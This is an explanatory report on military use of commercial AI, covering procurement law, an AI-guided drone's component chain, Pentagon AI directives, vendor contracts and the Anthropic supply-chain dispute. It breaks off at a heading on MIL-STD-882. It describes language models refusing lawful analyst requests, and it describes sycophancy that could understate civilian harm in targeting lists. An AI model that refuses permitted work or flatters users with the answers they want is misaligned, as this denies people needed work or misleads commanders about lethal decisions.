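# Commercial off-the-shelf AI in military systems and the neglect of added safety layers

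## What commercial off-the-shelf AI is and where it sits in a military system

Commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) AI is artificial intelligence sold in quantity on the civilian market that a military buys without modification. It includes hardware, such as cameras and small computing boards that run neural networks, and software, such as object detectors (programs that find and label things in a picture), large language models, and platforms that combine an organisation's data. Armed forces now put these products into drones, missiles and the systems that help staff officers choose targets. Their makers designed them for factories, shops and offices, where a mistake usually costs money. Weapons engineers expect tests by someone other than the seller and an analysis of how a device could hurt the wrong people. Civilian products normally come with neither, so the buyer has to add them.

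A military that does not want a COTS product can get the same function in other ways. It can buy a modified commercial product, which is a civilian item adapted for the customer, such as Defense Llama, Scale AI's military version of Meta's Llama language model. It can also pay a contractor to design a custom system to a military specification, or have its own engineers build one in-house. With a custom or in-house system, the military can ask for safety evidence from the start of the design. A COTS product is designed before the military gets involved, although thousands of civilian users may by then have found faults that a small military project would have missed. Most weapons combine these routes, so it makes more sense to apply the labels to each part than to the whole weapon.

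### What counts as commercial in law

American law defines COTS much as people ordinarily use the term. Under section 104 of Title 41 (*Public Contracts*) of the U.S. Code, an off-the-shelf item must be a commercial product, sell in substantial quantities in the commercial marketplace, and reach the government in the same form as it reaches other customers.

Section 103 defines a much wider category, "commercial product". A product qualifies if it is "of a type customarily used by the general public" or by private organisations for non-governmental purposes, and someone has sold, leased or licensed it to the public, or offered to. It still qualifies after "minor modifications made to meet Federal Government requirements". A separate section of the U.S. Code extends the label to parts, so a weapon that no civilian could buy may contain commercial components.

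The words "of a type" can let a product count as commercial with little evidence of civilian use. The DoD Inspector General's *Improvements Needed on DoD Procurements from Robertson Fuel Systems* (2015) covers nine contracts with an Arizona company that makes crash-resistant, self-sealing fuel tanks for military machines such as the Apache and Black Hawk helicopters. On six of them, contracting officers (the officials who sign purchases) had classed the goods as commercial, or as commercial "of a type", based on the company's catalogue and claims. The auditors found no evidence of a commercial market for these tanks, and on four of the six contracts the officers had also called the modifications minor without documenting why. Robertson maintained that its products met the definition. The audit concerned prices rather than safety. When the Government Accountability Office reviews such decisions,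 it largely defers to the buying agency and steps in only when the decision is unreasonable, according to one of its rulings reproduced on Wifcon, a website about federal contracting.

The same loophole applies to AI purchases. In *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, Toh and Gledhill (2025) point to the Navy's autonomous underwater drones, which are made by the weapons company Anduril and count as commercial. Anduril says it builds them from off-the-shelf components. Toh and Gledhill, both critics of loose procurement rules, argue that customisation such as the ability to carry and discharge weapons makes it hard to see how the public could ever buy one. An AI system that a contract describes as commercial may therefore never have been used by civilians, and may not be COTS.

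### An AI-guided drone, part by part

In a hypothetical strike, a small drone flies to a stretch of road, a program on board finds a truck in the camera image, an operator confirms the target, and the drone dives and explodes. The Russian V2U is a real drone to compare with this example. Ukrainian defence intelligence published details of its parts in 2025.

The camera is almost always commercial. The V2U has a Sony image sensor, according to United24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia's AI-powered V2U strike drone*. Low sun can wash out the image and vibration can blur it, but the camera still delivers it, and every later step works from that image.

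The computing board that runs the AI is usually commercial as well. The V2U carries a Chinese minicomputer, the Leetop A203, built around a Jetson Orin module from the American company NVIDIA (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). If the board overheats, it slows down, and the drone steers by old information. At 40 metres a second, the drone flies 20 metres during a half-second delay. If the board restarts during the dive, the drone loses its target.

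The object detector runs on that board. Integrators, the companies or military offices that assemble bought components into a working system, often take a public civilian model and retrain it on military pictures, which makes it a modified commercial product. For each object in the frame, the detector outputs a rectangle, a label and a score between 0 and 1. The integrator picks a threshold, say 0.6, and the drone ignores detections that score below it. With a lower threshold, the drone misses fewer trucks but accepts more tractors mislabeled as trucks. Missing a truck wastes a drone, but mistaking a tractor for one may kill a farmer.

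The detector's errors also depend on where the drone flies. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes brittleness, a rapid fall in performance outside the conditions of the training data, sometimes because of changes that a person would think irrelevant. In one scenario, a targeting model trained on forest data misidentifies vehicles in a desert. This gap between training data and conditions of use is called distribution shift. It is hard to notice from outside because the detector can give a wrong label a high score.

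The autopilot keeps the drone level and steers it to a position. Small drones commonly use open-source or hobby-market autopilots. An autopilot error sends the drone to the wrong place, where the detector may correctly find a truck that belongs to somebody else. The V2U has only one satellite-navigation module and also navigates by comparing the live camera view with stored photographs of the terrain, so fog that hampers target recognition can disrupt navigation too.

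Cheap drones use commercial radios. The V2U uses a 4G modem-router with a Ukrainian mobile carrier's SIM card, according to Espreso, a Ukrainian news outlet. When the radio link drops, the operator can neither see the target nor call off the attack. The integrator decides beforehand whether the drone then turns back, ditches or carries on.

The operator's screen is typically a commercial tablet or a pair of video goggles. If the image freezes, the operator can approve an attack on a road that has since filled with people. A definite label over a blurry shape also encourages quick approval. Because the operator looks through the same camera that feeds the detector, glare can mislead both at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one condition defeats both a component and its safeguard.

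Ukrainian investigators told the New York Times that drones Russia tested between May and July 2026 made the final strike decision without a human operator, according to Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?*. Air defence officials said that one of these drones killed three people on 6 July. The evidence comes from one side in the war and from wreckage, from which it is easier to identify the hardware than to establish what the software did.

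The fuze, which sets off the explosive, is the last part of the chain and the least likely to be commercial. Military fuzes stay inert until the weapon has left its launcher, though makers of improvised drones often use something simpler. A fuze that fires early can kill the launch crew, and one that never fires leaves a live explosive on the ground. The fuze has no information about what the target is, so even one that works perfectly will detonate on a tractor that was targeted by mistake. The commercial parts are mostly used early in the chain, where the target is chosen, while the most demanding military engineering is at the end, too late to correct that choice.

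### A language model inside a data platform

A decision-support system gathers information and proposes actions to people who can order a strike, but it does not fire weapons itself. A prominent American example is the Maven Smart System, made by the data-analytics company Palantir. GovConWire's *Palantir receives $100M Army contract for Maven Smart System expansion* lists logistics, joint fires and targeting among its uses. Maven reportedly included Anthropic's language model Claude when Rosen and Anderson-Samways wrote *AI Decision Support Systems*. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support systems.

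In one hypothetical scenario, an analyst asks an AI system for targets in an area. The system combines intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. The analyst picks a target and requests strike options. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only the aircraft already on station. The system returns one whose bomb has a larger blast radius, and a commander and a military lawyer weigh the choice.

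Most of the incoming data belongs to the government, and it may contain errors such as an old address or a false signal that the enemy planted. The platform is a commercial product with military additions. If it attaches a report to the wrong building, the mistake carries into everything built on that report. The language model, usually commercial too, can add a fact that none of the sources contain. It can also be sycophantic, tending to give users the answer they seem to want, such as a low estimate of civilian harm. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that researchers have observed this last kind of failure in experiments and that it could plausibly occur in operations, but they do not claim that it has occurred in Maven. A person under time pressure is at the end of the chain, in place of the drone's fuze, and may trust the list too readily.

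How far an integrator can investigate a bad answer depends on whether the model is open or closed. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers only send questions and receive answers. Dahlgren (2024), in *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, argues that access to weights is often crucial for diagnosing failures and helps contractors retune a model when conditions change. Integrators who use a closed model must largely deal with these problems from outside the model.

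### Safety layers, and who answers for what

A safety layer is anything an integrator adds around a component to prevent, catch or limit its errors. On the drone, it could be a map boundary beyond which the warhead cannot arm, or a rule that the drone ditches if the radio link fails. It could also be a runtime monitor, a separate mechanism that checks a component's behaviour during operation and overrides the component when it leaves set bounds, for instance when the rectangle marking the target jumps across the screen between frames. A human check is also a safety layer, provided the person has the time and information to say no.

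Such layers support three properties that people often confuse. Reliability means a system does its job under stated conditions as often as its makers promise. Safety means it does not cause unacceptable harm to people it should not harm, including its own crew. Security means it withstands deliberate interference. An attack drone that never explodes is fairly safe but completely unreliable. One that always dives on whatever its detector marks may look reliable on a test range but be dangerous in a town. Either may also be insecure if an enemy can take over its radio.

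An example with invented numbers shows how reliability and safety interact. Suppose each of the drone's seven parts works on 99 flights in 100, independently of the others. All seven then work on about 93 flights in 100 (0.99^7). If the detector is right on only 85 flights in 100, the figure drops to 80, and improving the radio or the fuze will recover little of the difference. Now add a monitor that stops many attacks on wrong targets but also calls off one good attack in ten. Successful attacks fall from 80 to 72 per 100 flights. Claims about reliability have to specify the measure, because the safety layer has reduced the number of trucks destroyed but may have increased the share of attacks that hit what the operator meant to hit.

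Several parties share responsibility for these properties. The vendor is often responsible for little more than the product as sold. NVIDIA's warranty for Jetson boards covers defects in materials and workmanship and excludes software and other people's modifications. NVIDIA's *Jetson FAQ* explains that the modules ship without software and that the customer loads it. The company's *Copyright & License Notices* states that the product is not fault tolerant, disclaims any warranty for uses where a failure could threaten life, and makes suitability and testing the "customer's sole responsibility". Because lawyers write such notices to limit liability, the notices don't show how often the boards fail, but they do make clear that the vendor has not done the safety work for a weapon.

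That work falls to the integrator, who must make the assembled system reliable, analyse its hazards, build the safety layers and close off routes for attack. The programme office, the government team that runs the purchase, decides how much reliability to demand and what risks to accept, and pays for the work. An independent tester, who builds none of this, checks whether the claims made for the system are true. In the United States, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) heads the Pentagon office that independently oversees the last major round of tests.

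### Two kinds of testing

Developmental testing happens during design, to find faults while engineers can still fix them cheaply. For the drone, engineers might run the detector on thousands of labelled pictures, discover that it mistakes tractors for trucks, and retrain it. Operational testing checks whether typical users can make the weapon work in realistic combat conditions. Ordinary soldiers might launch the drone at dusk, in rain, while somebody jams the radio.

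AI that performs well in development can perform much worse in operation. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon whose developers trained its model on data from many climates but checked it only in temperate Europe. As they tune it to do well there, it can get worse in the tropics, and nobody finds out until it is used there. Toh and Gledhill add that contractors often disclose little about how they trained their AI. Testers then struggle to identify which conditions are unfamiliar to it. If the programme has merged developmental and operational testing, they also struggle to tell a fixable fault from a concept that does not work.

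Each of these steps takes money and time, and a buyer who chose a commercial product to save both has a reason to skip some of them. Whether buying commercial AI leads militaries to skip safety work and whether skipping it makes their weapons less reliable are separate questions that need separate evidence. A programme can skip the work and still field a reliable weapon if the civilian product happens to be good enough for the job, and a programme that does all of it can still field a poor one. Militaries also leave out tests on custom systems. A fair comparison is between the commercial weapon and what the military would otherwise have got for the same money and time, which may be a custom system some years later, or nothing.

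## Laws, directives and contracts: why militaries buy commercial AI

Since 1994, American law has directed federal agencies, including the armed forces, to prefer commercial products. In 2025 and 2026 the Pentagon strengthened that preference and attached deadlines to it. Most of the orders are public, as are the reasons officials gave for them. These documents are good evidence of what leaders wanted and ordered, but weak evidence of whether their staff complied or how the weapons turned out.

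### The reasons officials give

Civilian companies now do most of the research. The US federal government paid for about two thirds of American research and development in the mid-1960s and about a fifth by the early 2020s, according to the National Science Foundation. In its January 2026 AI strategy memorandum, the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, plans to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors are putting into American AI (Department of War, 2026). It also orders special pay and hiring rules because it has to compete with civilian companies for engineers.

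Officials also expect to save money and time by buying commercially. In its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, published in November 2025, the Department of War promises to buy as much as possible on the commercial market for this reason. The strategy says the defence industry has shrunk from 51 prime contractors (the companies that hold the main contract for a weapon) after the Cold War to five. It says those five build superb weapons, but in small numbers and with obsolescent parts, while commercial products get cheaper and better with each generation.

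Upgrades matter more for AI than for most equipment. A tank can serve for forty years, but a language model may have a better successor within months. A military that rents the model gets the successor without paying to develop it.

The last reason is the pace of rivals. *Modern Software Acquisition to Speed Delivery, Boost Warfighter Lethality*, from the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, which buys aircraft and their software, promises a first usable product in under a year and a force that adapts before adversaries can respond. This reason fits awkwardly with buying commercial products, since rivals can often buy them too. Russia's V2U drone, for example, carries an American NVIDIA module. A commercial part gives an army an advantage only until the enemy adopts it, which helps explain why American officials care so much about adopting quickly. It also leads them to see every month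 of testing as a month of lost advantage.

### From Perry's memorandum to the 2025 overhaul

Until the 1990s, military contracts usually included military specifications, which described in detail how to build a product and from what materials. In a June 1994 memorandum titled *Specifications & Standards: A New Way of Doing Business*, Defense Secretary William Perry directed buyers to use commercial standards, or performance specifications that state what a product must do and leave the design to the seller. Anyone who still wanted a military specification for a major purchase had to justify it and obtain a waiver. Perry wanted lower costs and access to civilian electronics, which had overtaken military electronics.

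His reform still allowed safety requirements, since a performance specification can require a fuze to survive a two-metre drop just as firmly as a military specification can. But the military specifications had automatically included requirements accumulated over decades, and after the reform someone in the programme office had to think of each one and write it down.

Congress passed the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act the same year. It required agencies to research the market before writing their requirements and to buy commercial items where practicable. It also exempted sellers of those items from many rules that apply to other contractors. The broad legal category of "commercial product" grew out of this law and its later amendments.

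Many technology companies still stayed away, because a defence contract meant months of paperwork for a small customer. In 2015 the Pentagon opened an office in Silicon Valley, now the Defense Innovation Unit, to reach them. The office developed a procedure called a commercial solutions opening, in which the military publishes a short description of a problem, such as spotting small drones at night. Companies pitch products they already have or nearly have, and the best pitch wins a contract for a prototype.

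That contract is usually an other transaction agreement, which is exempt from many procurement rules, including the usual competition requirements. Toh and Gledhill explain that Congress first gave this authority to the military's research arm, to make it easier to work with private researchers, and later extended it to the whole department. A company whose prototype succeeds can move on to a production contract without competing again. They cite Government Accountability Office figures showing that awards through these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024. These figures cover all kinds of technology, not only AI.

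Some checks remain on the largest awards. A senior official must certify that the agreement meets one of four legal conditions and is essential to national security, according to JD Supra's *DOD Mandates Use of Software Acquisition Pathway for Software Development Procurements*. For awards above $500 million, Congress must also have 30 days' written notice. These requirements govern who may sign and when, but set no standard for how well the product has to work.

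In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told every part of the department to buy software through commercial solutions openings and other transaction agreements by default, according to Defense Daily's *Hegseth Signs Memo Directing DoD ‘Maximize’ Use Of Tools*. An expert quoted in Defense One's *Pentagon aims to accelerate acquisition of new tech through software-contracting change* called this a "big deal" because it would push the military to stop spending money and time on building software that someone already sells. The order covers weapons as well as office systems. The Defense Acquisition University's *SW Lethality Directive FAQs* (2025) says that existing programmes should also switch their software to the faster route at the next convenient point, such as the start of production.

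President Trump extended the preference beyond software in April 2025 with an executive order on defence acquisition. It put commercial solutions first, favoured other transaction agreements in general, and required the Pentagon to plan an overhaul of the whole acquisition system. In the resulting strategy of November 2025, the Department of War asks its staff to accept more risk and to replace "a culture of compliance" with one of speed. It wants buyers to favour weapons that meet a need sooner, even if they do not meet every requirement. How much that matters depends on the requirement. A drone that flies 10 km/h slower than planned is still useful, but one whose fuze has not been drop-tested may kill its operators.

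In the strategy, however, officials promise more test ranges and equipment, "rigor in execution", and more competition without a loss of quality. They also plan to cut the number of people who oversee testing.

### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum goes further than any of these documents. It calls for an "AI-first" force and orders seven projects to lead the shift. One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Another, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million military and civilian staff access to the leading American models. Each project has a single leader, reports monthly, and must show users something within six months.

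The passage headed "AI Model Parity" bears most directly on commercial AI. Hegseth writes that the department cannot work with models that are months or years old. He tells the Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs the Pentagon's AI efforts, to arrange with vendors for the newest models to reach users within 30 days of public release. The ability to do this must be "a primary procurement criterion" for future models.

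This rule ties the military's schedule to the vendor's, because the 30 days begin when a company releases a model. The company may release it because it is ready to sell or because a competitor has just released one. The rule could also improve reliability, since new models often correct the faults of old ones, and Hegseth says that they are becoming "more robust every day". If an office takes two years to approve a model, its users are left with faults that newer models may have corrected. But a new version may also fail at something the old version did well, so tests of the old version are not reliable evidence about the new one.

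Hegseth then lists "blockers", including data sharing, authorisations to operate (the security approvals that software needs before it may run on a military network), "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", and the word "other" places testing and certification among those policies. A programme manager who reads the sentence quickly will probably take it that way, although it could also mean that Hegseth wants to remove whatever slows testing down.

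The memorandum creates a Barrier Removal Board to deal with blockers. The board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. It therefore cannot waive the basic duty to carry out operational testing, which is in Title 10 of the U.S. Code. But much of the rest of weapons safety depends on the Pentagon's own policies, including its directive on autonomous weapons, and the board appears able to waive those. The memorandum gives no sign of how often the board would use this power, or on which requirements.

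In the memorandum's most quoted sentence, Hegseth tells staff to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend, so many readers will read this as a decision to field systems that may do something else. In an office, alignment can also mean that everyone involved agrees. Hegseth does not define the word, and the office meaning would fit the surrounding paragraph, which is about cycle times and adoption rates. On either reading, he ranks two risks without giving evidence on the size of either. His ranking is easier to defend for a program that summarises supply reports than for one that picks targets, but he applies it to both.

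The department's metrics may affect its staff more than any single sentence in the memorandum. Officials must measure deployment speed, operational cycle length, usage and mission impact. Usage and impact will largely decide which systems keep their funding. Officials must also write benchmarks for "model objectivity", by which Hegseth means freedom from ideological tuning. He sets no metric for error rates. Mission impact could capture some errors, since units using a tool that misidentifies vehicles should win fewer engagements, but only after someone has used the tool in the field and noticed the problem. The memorandum has classified annexes, which may contain stricter rules for particular weapons.

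### The software instruction of September 2026

A Pentagon instruction is a standing rule that, unlike a secretary's memorandum, stays in force under later secretaries unless one of them changes it. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), in force since 8 September 2026, makes the preference for commercial products such a rule. Before they develop or acquire anything new, software teams must give priority to software the department already has, open-source software, COTS products, and programs that a vendor runs for them over a network. They should also use free open-source software before they buy a version with commercial support. The instruction covers weapons and office systems at any price, but it excludes research, as well as prototypes until they go into operational use.

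That exception could matter for AI because so much of it enters the military as a prototype under an other transaction agreement. A team can build a prototype without following these rules and comply with them only when soldiers are about to depend on the result.

The instruction also contains more about safety than the memorandum. It makes the under secretary for research responsible for guidance on building AI into software, with attention to assurance, safety and risk. That office must also find ways to check models, including any safety-critical behaviour, against data from real operations. One heading makes verifiable assurance a condition for operation. Operational testers must get involved early and accept automated test results as evidence if the results are realistic enough. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that a person must review and approve any change that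 AI tools write to a safety-critical function.

The instruction calls for a risk assessment of bought components. According to ExecutiveGov, another outlet that covers federal agencies, the factors are whether the supplier will keep the product going, whether the source is trustworthy, what other software the product depends on, how secure it is, how well it resists tampering, and whether a foreign government may have influence over it. Teams must also keep a software bill of materials, a list of everything inside the product. These measures would help find a hidden back door but would do little to reveal that an object detector mistakes tractors for trucks at dusk, because a detector with that fault can come from a trustworthy American company and contain no malicious code.

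The written rules add duties while shortening schedules, so they do not support a simple claim that the Pentagon has abandoned assurance. Audits are needed to determine whether programme offices have the people and money to meet both demands.

### Contracts with AI companies

By July 2025 the Pentagon had made agreements worth up to $800 million in total with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All four develop foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular uses. OpenAI's agreement runs for two years and is worth up to $200 million. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the companies agreed to develop military prototypes for logistics, intelligence and "warfighting". The prototypes are mostly modified commercial products.

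The price argument for buying commercial AI is strongest for leading models. Developing one takes computing centres and research staff, which vendors can pay for from sales to millions of customers. The Pentagon could not commission a comparable model for $200 million.

Early in 2026 the department sought to expand these agreements and run the models on its classified networks, where staff plan operations and handle secret intelligence. Google and OpenAI updated their contracts, according to *Il Pentagono vuole un modello più permissivo da OpenAI*, an article in the Italian technology publication Punto Informatico. Another round of agreements for classified networks followed in May 2026, and the article lists Microsoft, NVIDIA, Amazon Web Services and the start-up Reflection as later signatories. With this many suppliers, the Pentagon can compare models and replace one whose maker raises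 an objection.

The January memorandum gave officials 180 days to put the words "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. AI companies normally publish usage policies that forbid certain uses, such as designing weapons. Under the new clause, only the law limits how the department uses the AI, and the department's own lawyers interpret much of the law on military operations day to day.

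OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms with conditions of its own. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, according to Liberal.gr's *Ο Σαμ Άλτμαν ανακοινώνει συμφωνία με το Πεντάγωνο με «τεχνικές δικλίδες ασφαλείας»*, a Greek summary of a TechCrunch report. He also said OpenAI would build technical safeguards against misuse, send engineers to work with the Pentagon, and remain able to refuse requests that break its principles.

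### The Anthropic dispute

The military began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to the court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In January 2026 the Department of War asked to use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to give up two limits, on domestic surveillance and on lethal autonomous weapons, and they did not reach an agreement.

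The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Officials objected to letting a supplier decide such matters at all. Before the talks collapsed, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had not tried to restrict particular operations, but that in some cases AI could undermine democratic values instead of defending them. Afterwards, Hegseth accused the company of seeking a veto over military operations.

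On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. The designation rested on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

Anthropic won its case in California, where a judge ruled in August 2026 that the designation under Title 10 was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against the company for speaking out, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an account of both cases by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge noted that the government had also banned defence contractors from any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. She called the record offered to justify these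 measures "slim".

The federal appeals court in Washington, however, upheld Anthropic's exclusion under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. The majority found that fear reasonable and held that the statute does not require hostile intent by the supplier, though the dissenting judge thought it does.

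The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain the military's operations, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Competitors' products share this feature, since every developer of a closed model trains it in ways the customer cannot fully inspect. At the May hearing, one judge in the majority called the technology "a fundamental black box", and the other worried that the model was still unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. These objections apply to buying any such model for operations where lives depend on it, yet the department went on signing agreements with other vendors.

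Seventeen former national security officials asked the full appeals court to reconsider. They argued in a 20 October filing, described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, that Hegseth had announced his conclusion first and found the reasons afterwards. They also warned that a company cannot promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. The government responds that a military can't plan around a tool if its maker reserves the right to object.

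Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that on 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018. Until the court decides, the California injunction blocks the broader designation, while the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic's products out of its own contracts.

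### Limits on use and engineering for reliability

A vendor's limits on use are different from the engineering that makes a system reliable. A military can remove the limits without changing the engineering, so this dispute is not simply between a safe product and a dangerous one.

A contract clause that forbids a use does not change the model. If the parties delete the clause, the model will label the same photograph in the same way and make the same mistakes.

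Refusals are different because the developer trains them into the model. An intelligence analyst might ask for a summary of what is known about a chemical weapons depot, and the model might decline because the request resembles one a terrorist could make. For the analyst, whose task is lawful, this is a reliability failure, and a model with fewer such refusals would be a better military tool.

Contract documents provide good evidence that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals from OpenAI's models, but they don't settle whether it got them. The documents, which The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit, include a contract modification with OpenAI containing the phrase "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept also reports that a separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI had agreed to a modification with the same number. OpenAI's spokesman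 said that the released text was an earlier draft, that the company had rejected the phrase, and that the final contract does not contain it. However, The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the text was the signed version, but a few hours later told the reporters to disregard that because the department needed more time to look into it.

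The request could affect the model's reliability. The document is heavily redacted and doesn't specify which kinds of prompt the model should stop refusing. A model can decline because a policy forbids the answer or because it cannot tell what a blurry image shows, and an analyst needs to know when the image is unclear. If developers carelessly train a model to answer as often as possible, it may learn to guess. A careful developer could remove the policy refusals while keeping the admissions of doubt. Retraining also changes the model, so the developer or the integrator has to repeat earlier tests.

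Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons is a harder case because it also works as a safety layer, keeping a person in a position to stop a model's mistake before it causes an explosion. Removing the limit leaves the weapon with one safeguard fewer unless the integrator adds an equivalent, such as a rule that the warhead arms only after an operator confirms the target. Parnell's statement suggests that the Pentagon intends to keep people involved, though "human involvement" could mean a careful check or a single click.

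The quarrel with Anthropic is indirect evidence on whether safety work is neglected, because it shows a customer determined to control what it has bought. The January memorandum is more direct evidence, because in it Hegseth treats testing as an obstacle.

### Whether commercial products save money

True COTS products often do cost less, because thousands of other buyers pay the same price and a competitor would undercut a seller who charged too much. Officials present the lower price as obvious for commercial products in general, but the wider legal category doesn't guarantee that a product has other buyers or competitors to keep its price down.

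When a military is the only customer, it has no market price to compare with the seller's offer. Congress addressed this in 1962 with the Truth in Negotiations Act, after contractors had repeatedly overcharged the government. On contracts above a certain value, the seller must hand over its cost and pricing data, such as labour costs and invoices for recent sales, and certify that they are accurate, complete and current. If the data are false, the government can reclaim the amount it was overcharged as a result.

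Sellers of commercial products are exempt from the data rules, however large the contract. The rationale is that a market keeps their prices fair, but the exemption also covers products that are only "of a type" that the public buys. Toh and Gledhill give the example of Honeywell, which doubled the price of the Chinook helicopter's engine after it was designated commercial. In AI, the exemption covers the Army's licences for Palantir's Maven Smart System. Toh and Gledhill doubt that buyers can judge such prices by comparison, because the technology is new and few companies sell the most advanced models. Other transaction agreements are also exempt from the data rules, so AI products can be exempt by either route.

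Supporters of the exemption argue that the rules keep good companies away. A software firm may find it hard to calculate what it spent on training staff or developing code that it also sells elsewhere. Toh and Gledhill reply that companies already track such costs and can charge the government for reporting them. They also cite a 2022 Government Accountability Office study, which found that the vast majority of Pentagon contracts did not require certified data. The rules are therefore unlikely to cause general delay, although they could still deter a firm from the large contracts they do apply to.

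Contractors can also overcharge without the commercial label. TransDigm, which sells spare parts, kept 95 percent of its military contracts in one period below the value at which the law requires data. Auditors found that it made $20.8 million in excess profit through this and other loopholes. When Toh and Gledhill wrote in October 2025, the threshold was $2 million, and both houses of Congress were considering bills to raise it to $10 million. The November 2025 strategy lists the act among the rules that the department most wants to cut. Yet the Pentagon had earlier asked Congress to narrow the definition of a commercial product to products sold in substantial quantities to the public.

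The purchase price of commercial AI also leaves out the safety work that the buyer has to add. Suppose an army needs guidance systems for 2,000 drones. A contractor offers to design one for $30 million and build it for $2,000 apiece, for a total of $34 million, or $17,000 per drone. A commercial board and detector cost $1,000 per drone, but the integrator also needs $12 million for hazard analysis, tests and a runtime monitor. The total is then $14 million, or $7,000 per drone, which is still less than half the contractor's price. But a manager who leaves out the safety work can report a price of $1,000 per drone, and the seller's invoice won't show that the work is missing.

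Upgrades narrow the cost gap between the commercial and custom systems. If each new version of the detector needs $3 million of fresh tests, the commercial system becomes the more expensive one at the seventh upgrade, which comes in less than two years if a new version is released every three months. This comparison favours the custom system because it assumes that system needs no upgrades. An army might also sensibly skip some versions of the commercial one, but under the 30-day rule of January 2026, the department has told its staff not to skip versions of a foundation model. Buying commercial saves money and constant upgrades bring benefits, but a programme that pays for proper tests may not get all of both.

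### The United Kingdom and China

Britain's reasons for buying commercial AI resemble America's, but Britain is less hostile to testing. In its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* of June 2022, the Ministry of Defence treated civilian industry as the source of much AI innovation and cited rivals' investment as a reason to hurry. It published a policy on safe and responsible use the same day. The *Strategic Defence Review* of June 2025 added deadlines for signing contracts: two years for a major platform such as a ship, one year for an upgrade to part of one, and three months for the rapid use of commercial technology. The deadlines cover only signing, so the ministry can still choose to test a product for a year before fielding it. The reviewers also wanted at least 10 percent of the equipment budget spent on novel technologies, and they pointed to the speed of innovation in Ukraine.

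Chinese leaders also cite competition, and they believe their forces are behind. The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) describes AI as a new focus of international competition and calls for technology to flow in both directions between civilian and military users, a policy known as military-civil fusion. A 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, warns of technological surprise and a widening gap between generations of equipment. Purchasing records suggest that the policy has had some effect. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines 343 contracts for AI equipment that the Chinese military awarded in 2020. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies, many founded after 2010, rather than the large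 state-owned arms makers. The report used public records, so its count omits secret purchases, which may go more often to state firms.

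## Safety engineering: what it takes to make a bought component fit for a weapon

In the United States, the safety work a buyer must add to a commercial component follows MIL-STD-882, a Pentagon standard for finding the ways a system could hurt people and deciding what to do about them. A separate directive adds requirements for autonomous weapons. Both apply to bought components as well as custom ones. A buyer of commercial AI soon reaches steps that require information only the vendor has.

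### The steps in MIL-STD-882

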